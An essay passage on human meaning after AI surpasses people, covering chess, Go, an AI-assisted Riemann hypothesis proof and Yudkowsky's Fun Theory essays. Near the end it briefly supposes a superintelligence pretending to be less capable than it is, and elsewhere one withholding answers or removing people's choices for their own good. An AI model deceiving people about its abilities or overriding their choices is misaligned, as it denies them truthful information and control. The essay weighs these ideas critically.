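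Following IKEA's instructions takes little understanding, so it falls well short of living by your own strength. Yet even this small contribution made people like the result more. If this holds more widely, people might keep some of the satisfaction of making things when machines do most of the work, as long as they complete something themselves. But the finding that people would pay 30 cents more for a box they had assembled is weak evidence about what makes a life satisfying.

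### Chess and Go since the machines won

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and an ordinary phone can now beat any human. People kept playing. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million members in December 2022, which suggests that a game can survive when machines play it far better than any human. The figure doesn't show that computers made chess more attractive, because many of those accounts must be dormant, and a pandemic and a popular television series about a chess prodigy helped attract members.

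In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, four games to one. Lee retired three years later. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". For him, at least, being surpassed spoiled the game. Participation figures are less useful for Go, because the number of players in Japan had been falling for decades before AlphaGo.

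The professional Go players who stayed made markedly better decisions after programs became superhuman. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves were more often good. Because a program scored the moves, professionals could also score well by memorizing openings it rates highly, which probably explains some of the improvement.

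An important difference between Go professionals and the Turkish students is that the rules forbid the professionals to use the machine during a game. They can study with it all week but must then play without it, so they have a strong reason to learn from it. Suits's rule against the most efficient means also protects the player's skill.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has no such rule. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it within a day.

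It isn't obvious whose achievement AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof, but its president, Martin Bridson, said that it had not decided whether to pay and that the rules date from before AI (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compared news of the proof to waking up and finding that a mountain you had always seen from your bedroom window had vanished. The comparison fits mathematics better than chess, because nobody can be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis again, whereas a chess player can start a new game tomorrow against another human, and it doesn't matter that a computer would have won.

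Mathematicians had already felt this in October, when the AI company OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses. Henry Wilton called open problems a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or even centuries and that gave them long-term goals. Nicholas Williams thought the ability to solve problems would no longer distinguish a mathematician, and said "this feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems". A few days before the release, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard described a doctoral student who got stuck on a step in their research. ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was, though Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field.

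Many mathematicians say that understanding is the work that remains for them. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that mathematicians should care less about who proves a result first and more about explaining it, checking it and working it into the textbooks. He would count a computer-verified proof as incomplete if no human could explain it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, arguing that a proof must by definition give humans insight. That seems too strong, because it would mean that nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and we do know. But Buzzard was right to say, just after the announcement, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

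Buzzard rejects the cynical charge that mathematicians discovered their love of understanding only when machines took over the proving, and the record supports him. William Thurston argued for the importance of understanding in 1994, from his own experience. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that, as a young man, he proved theorems in one field so quickly, and explained them so poorly, that other mathematicians left and the field died. People now fear that AI will have the same effect.

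Explaining is less certain to stay a human job. Within days of the announcement, a team at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, McBurnett notes, and Michael Rubinstein published a 265-page exposition that three AI systems wrote at his direction. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be far better than professional mathematicians at what they do now.

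Daniel Litt answers even that case by imagining a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them. He wrote that mathematicians would be thrilled and would immediately start asking questions and working until they understood the answers. This is plausible because nobody can understand something for you, short of a machine that edits brains. But Litt's mathematicians would be reading proofs instead of discovering them, and if Yudkowsky is right that discovering is more fun, they would lose something even while learning more than any mathematician before them. People who loved mathematics for the ideas would keep most of what they had, but those who loved it for the discovery would have to treat it as a game and stay away from the library, as some people already refuse to look up the solution to a crossword.

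*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI and warned that the same methods could make AI better at building AI. His reaction was mostly about this danger rather than about fun. The danger bears on the question of whether people will have anything worthwhile to do, because that question matters only if they survive.

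### People who are still needed

Most of the people in these studies, such as students facing exams and doctors with patients to treat, needed skills or the income that skills bring. This could distort the evidence in either direction. Need keeps people in practice, so those without it might lose far more skill than the Norwegian doctors did. But need also makes being overtaken more frightening. When Henry Bradford worried in Proofs and Prompts about how a young scholar could now establish themselves, he was talking partly about careers. A guaranteed income would ease that fear, though it wouldn't restore any open problems.

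Amateur chess comes closest to the world Bostrom describes because it produces nothing that anyone needs. But an amateur who loses to her phone may still spend her days nursing patients or raising children, work that machines can't yet take over. We don't know how much her enjoyment of chess depends on being useful elsewhere.

The studies are also short. Wu and colleagues compared one task with the next, the Polish comparison covers six months, and the Norwegian trial ran for less than four years. All the participants formed their habits while growing up having to do most things for themselves. A child who had a superintelligence from birth might never form those habits, or might form better ones, but no such child exists yet to study.

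## What should a benevolent superintelligence leave for people to do?

Suppose people build a superintelligence that cares about them. Its designers would have to decide what it should do for a child born the next day. The child might never learn to do anything if the superintelligence did everything, but without its help might die of a disease it could have cured. Yudkowsky worked on this problem in four essays, which LessWrong dates from 25 December 2008 to 2 January 2009.

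### Help that doesn't steer

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky describes living by your own strength as steering your own future, with some understanding of how your actions lead to results. A human helper leaves you plenty to steer because no human can foresee or control very much, but a superintelligence might leave you nothing. Its help could be so thorough that your choices no longer affected the outcome, or so reliable that you stopped trying, as some heirs to large fortunes do.

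Yudkowsky illustrates the loss of control with money. An AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000 predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. Although the gift is small, your work made no difference to how much you ended up with, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would earn nothing. A character in his essay argues that an AI that simply gave you $1,000,000 would interfere with your life less. The table shows why, assuming that the AI always predicts correctly.

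| The AI's policy | If you work | If you don't | What your work adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

Yudkowsky admits it is strange that whether $250 is a harmless gift now depends on how the AI decided to give it. A commenter on the essay proposed a neater test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. This is better because people could in principle check an AI's policy without knowing its every thought. The test also handles another case in the essay, in which the AI gives you $1 million because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. If that AI would have given more to someone who worked less, it is only topping you up to a higher target.

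Yudkowsky proposes a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. People keep an aeroplane in the air by learning how gravity works and designing a wing, not by pleading for help. He took the idea of such rules from the law, where courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the consequences of their actions and plan around them.

But some of the rules he wants are not much like gravity. In the *31 Laws of Fun* he allows a hot stove to blister anyone who touches it, but he doesn't want a moment's inattention to put anyone in a wheelchair for life, and no simple law of physics separates the two accidents. Another reader worried that improved rules might be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence, and people would be living under an alien mind after all. Better bodies would help, since a spine that regrew would keep people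 out of wheelchairs without anyone watching for accidents. But protecting a toddler from a cruel parent would still require something that can recognise cruelty and step in.

A superintelligence would also foresee how each set of rules would affect each person, so it could steer people just by picking the rules. To avoid this, it would have to choose the rules on general grounds and ignore what it knew about which people would gain.

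### The Culture's Minds

The Culture, a civilisation in the science fiction novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, is a well-known example of a society that machines look after completely. According to Banks's *A few notes on The Culture*, several humanoid species formed it about nine thousand years ago. Superintelligences called Minds run its ships and cities. Its people live in perfect health for about four centuries and have no need for money.

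In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky complains that when people in the Culture want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out. He adds that these people don't seem to get any smarter in four hundred years. But his main complaint is that the Minds replace them as the main characters. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch with the supposed help of four children he didn't need.

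The Culture's citizens justify their comfortable lives by the good works their society does for less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky rejects this, because the Culture's superintelligent Minds could do such work better and faster, and because rescuing people should be finished as quickly as possible. He would either keep superintelligences out of humans' activities or change people's emotions so that being overshadowed didn't bother them. He prefers the first option for people who already exist. They could grow more intelligent gradually and decide later whether to create Minds. Meanwhile, he would try to make the first superintelligence a powerful process without experiences, since creating a new kind of conscious being can't be undone.

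When CNN asked Banks whether he would like to live in the Culture, he replied, "Good grief yes, heck, yeah, oh it's my secular heaven" (quoted in Jacobs 2009, *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*). A reader called conscious bob told Yudkowsky that people in the novels leave and join the Culture all the time. This is a good defence of the Culture as a place to live, because those who find it stifling can leave. Another reader argued that humans do need the Minds, to stop the few who would seek glory through war. But the Minds could prevent wars without taking part in people's other pursuits.

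Chess gives Yudkowsky some support. Computers can beat every human player, but tournaments exclude them and people still play. Excluding machines wasn't enough for Lee Sedol, though, who retired from Go because he knew that something unbeatable existed.

Gradual growth is also difficult because, as one commenter pointed out, among six billion people somebody will want to become a Mind immediately. The AI could hold that person back to protect everyone else's self-respect, or it could let that person overshadow the rest as thoroughly as any machine would. Yudkowsky's proposal seems to need a limit on how fast people can improve themselves, which those held back would have reason to resent.

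### Shortcuts and locks

An AI can do harm by what it offers people, even if it forces nothing on them. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with a corridor that bypasses all the enemies and gives you everything you would have won by fighting them. He thinks the game would be less fun even if you never took the corridor but could always see it.

The helicopter at Carla's base camp is a corridor of this kind. It didn't reduce what she achieved by climbing Everest, but it might still have spoiled her enjoyment. Two commenters on the essay describe real games like this. In *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, players can avoid nearly every obstacle by crawling through ventilation shafts, and one commenter thought this undermined an otherwise well-designed game. The other plays *Skyrim* on a hard setting and finds it more satisfying overall, despite the temptation to make it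 easier after every difficult battle.

A shortcut can be tempting without ruining a challenge. Most chess players still enjoy the game, even though their phones could give them unbeatable advice. The difference from *Deus Ex* may be that crawling through the shafts is a legitimate way to play, while consulting a phone during a chess game is cheating. If so, people can often rule out a shortcut themselves by agreeing not to use it, and the AI needn't hide it.

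Yudkowsky's other evidence is weaker. He cites research suggesting that more choices can make people less happy, but a reader linked to a 2009 post reporting that this effect isn't robust. He also recalls an experiment in which people who resisted a cookie did worse on later mental tests, but larger experiments on resisting temptation have since found little or no such effect.

*Devil's Offers* (2008) deals with options that could destroy whoever takes them. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, superintelligences help adults do anything peaceful, including rewriting their own brains. One weak moment in a life of many centuries could ruin someone permanently. Yudkowsky would leave such options in the world but make them hard to reach. Anyone who wanted to edit their brain would have to learn neuroscience and build the instruments, and by then they would probably understand the danger.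 In the most dangerous fields, he suggests, the AI might even ban standard textbooks, so that people had to make the discoveries themselves, which would also give them the joy of discovery.

Commenters doubted that these locks would work. One thought that being able to recreate a power was weak evidence that you would use it well, and another noted that making a change is easier than fixing one that has gone wrong. A brilliant neuroscientist in despair would get through every lock. The same discussion included better protections. Characters in Wright's novel can sign a contract that lets a guardian restrain them by force, and Windows XP restores your old screen settings unless you confirm the new ones within a few seconds. A brain edit could also undo itself after a week unless it is confirmed. The edited person might be happy to confirm it, so a friend who knew them before should have to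 agree too. This would protect careless people without taking textbooks from everyone else.

### A sick child and an unsolved theorem

Suppose a six-year-old girl has a fatal disease and a superintelligence could cure it. Nearly everything in these essays favours doing so. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI succeeded. Some researcher would lose the chance to discover the cure, but that is no reason to let the girl die. The cure would also give her decades in which to direct her own life. Yudkowsky's preference for stable rules affects only how the AI should help. If it healed the children whose parents begged most movingly, people would learn to pray to it. A medicine that any clinic could give would treat everyone alike.

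Suppose that mathematicians have failed for eighty years to prove a theorem, and that the AI knows a proof. Nobody's health depends on it, and publishing it would permanently end the search for everyone. In Law 20, Yudkowsky writes that telling people truths they haven't worked out is "not always helping them", which favours silence, or perhaps a hint for those who ask. In the Turkish maths trial, hints avoided the harm that ready answers caused. But "not always" is weak, and Yudkowsky doesn't apply it to theorems in these essays, so the rules suggest that the AI may keep quiet but doesn't have to.

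The difficult case is a proof that contains a method for designing the drug the girl needs. If the disease kills 10,000 children a year and mathematicians would take another twenty years to find the proof, 200,000 children would die in the meantime. No amount of pleasure in discovery could justify those deaths.

But the AI might not have to choose. It could hand over the drug and keep the proof to itself. Doctors would then be using a medicine nobody understood, much like the neat buttons Yudkowsky complained about. That seems a minor drawback. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and figuring out how the new drug works would give chemists something worthwhile to do.

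This compromise fails if the AI can't provide the drug without revealing the proof. Doctors might need the method to design a different dose for each patient, or any good chemist might be able to work out the proof from the drug. In either case, the AI should help the children, even though the mathematicians would lose the chance to solve the problem themselves.

The decision is harder when it is unclear whether a discovery would save lives. Pure mathematics sometimes turns out to be useful decades later, so no human committee could promise that keeping a theorem secret would do no harm. A superintelligence could judge this far better. But if everyone knew that it published whatever could save lives, mathematicians could infer from its silence that no life depended on their theorem. Some would be relieved and get on with the work, but others who had hoped it might matter to someone would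 be crushed.

### Deciding for people who want the answer

A ninety-year-old mathematician who has worked on a theorem all her life might want to read the proof before she dies. If the AI refuses to show it to her, it protects other people's fun by depriving her of it. Yudkowsky's readers saw this problem too, and one said that if the AI banned textbooks, his future selves would "scream bloody murder".

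Yudkowsky accepts that a benevolent superintelligence might not offer some choices. He knows someone who is afraid of flying and drives across the country instead, although driving is more dangerous, and he thinks our wish to keep control is often a similar mistake. When a reader of *Harmful Options* asked whom you would trust to remove your choices, someone conceded in reply that adults are rarely justified in removing choices from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. Parents are different because they know much more than their children and usually care about them.

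Parents are supposed to make themselves unnecessary, and their authority ends when the child grows up. A superintelligence would have a far greater advantage in knowledge over us than any parent has over a child, and if it always stays far ahead, its authority might never end. This is a good reason to limit that authority to preventing harms that people can't undo, such as a ruined brain, rather than things like reading a proof too early.

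People also differ in what they want to do for themselves. One critic of Yudkowsky's laws complained that they leave too little room for specialization and gifts, since someone may want to play the flute today but wait several centuries before whittling one. A person who loves hard mathematics may be happy never to churn butter. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, observes that descriptions of utopia that emphasise particular lifestyles and daily activities end up sounding totalitarian. Yudkowsky's laws could have the same fault if an AI decided for everyone which challenges were worth keeping.

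The obvious remedy is to let people choose. The AI could show the proof to the ninety-year-old, and mathematicians who preferred to search could agree among themselves not to look. News of a famous proof would be hard to avoid, but they could still try to find one themselves after hearing it exists, while someone who wants the answer and can't get it has no alternative. So telling those who ask seems the better default, at least when the answer isn't dangerous.

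The four essays are also mostly about what a machine might do to one person's projects. Many people would say their lives are meaningful mainly because of their family and friends, whom a superintelligence could also displace. *Varieties of Doom* (2025), an essay on the different things people fear from AI, begins with the fear that machines will satisfy every human desire better than another human could. It discusses *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella in which a superintelligence creates a circle of friends for each person. These friends are full people, but they exist to suit that person.

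Yudkowsky's *31 Laws* similarly advises utopian authors not to give people artificially perfect partners, because this would reduce their need to deal with one another. That need may be the most important thing for an AI to leave alone. A mathematician can look for another theorem if an AI proves theirs first, but if everyone in a village prefers machines to their neighbours, no one villager can restore what the village has lost. An AI could still help lonely people by introducing them to neighbours they would like.

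### Would it all be staged?

According to *Varieties of Doom*, a common hope in Yudkowsky's circle amounts to living on an AI's charity and inventing ever more elaborate games with its help. Much of their purpose would be to distract people from having no destiny outside the AI's care. Any challenge the AI could end in a second would exist only because the AI allowed it.

The AI could hide this by pretending to be less capable than it is. Yudkowsky rules that out because he wants to steer his life, not just believe that he does. People would have to know that the AI was holding back.

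The AI could also choose not to work out the proof. Then nobody would have the answer, and the search would be as real as any in the past. The AI would still have to investigate enough to check that no cure depended on the theorem, which for some theorems might mean proving them. Where it is possible, this seems the best arrangement, because nobody would be keeping the answer from mathematicians.

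*Varieties of Doom* also argues that nobody was ever free in the way Yudkowsky wants, because physics and circumstances already determine every decision. Yudkowsky can agree that physics determines what we do and still object to the AI that tops you up to a million, because that AI, unlike gravity, picks an outcome for you and adjusts whenever you try for a different one.

### God's excuse

Theodicy tries to explain why a good and all-powerful God permits evil. A common answer is that people need freedom, responsibility and hardship in order to grow. Yudkowsky thinks Fun Theory refutes this answer, because the present world falls short even by those standards. But a superintelligence that held back would have to give much the same answer to anyone who asked why it hadn't helped them.

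How good the answer is depends on what it is used to excuse. It is a terrible defence of childhood cancer, because a child who dies at six doesn't grow from the experience, but it works well for an unsolved theorem, which hardly needs defending. Yudkowsky says that it was "kind of an awful thing to do" for Aslan to leave Narnia to a century of winter and tyranny. A superintelligence that stayed out of human affairs would face the same criticism unless it removed any threat like the White Witch before it left and came back if another one appeared.

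A superintelligence can leave the work to people and still warn them about the dangers it sees. Yudkowsky's laws allow pain, and they allow people to become strong enough to harm themselves by mistake. A man might spend thirty years learning to edit his own brain, then make an error and lose the ability to love his children. If the AI saw this coming and kept quiet out of respect for his freedom, his children could fairly blame it, because a warning would have left him just as free. One reader of *Devil's Offers* wanted exactly this kind of warning, from a system that would tell him when a change wasn't going to do what he really wanted.

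Believers can't change the terms of creation, but people could keep the power to decide how much the AI does for them, which would give it a defence that God lacks. If they chose its restraint and could end it, they would have much less to complain about. Their children wouldn't have chosen it, so each generation would need the chance to change the terms.
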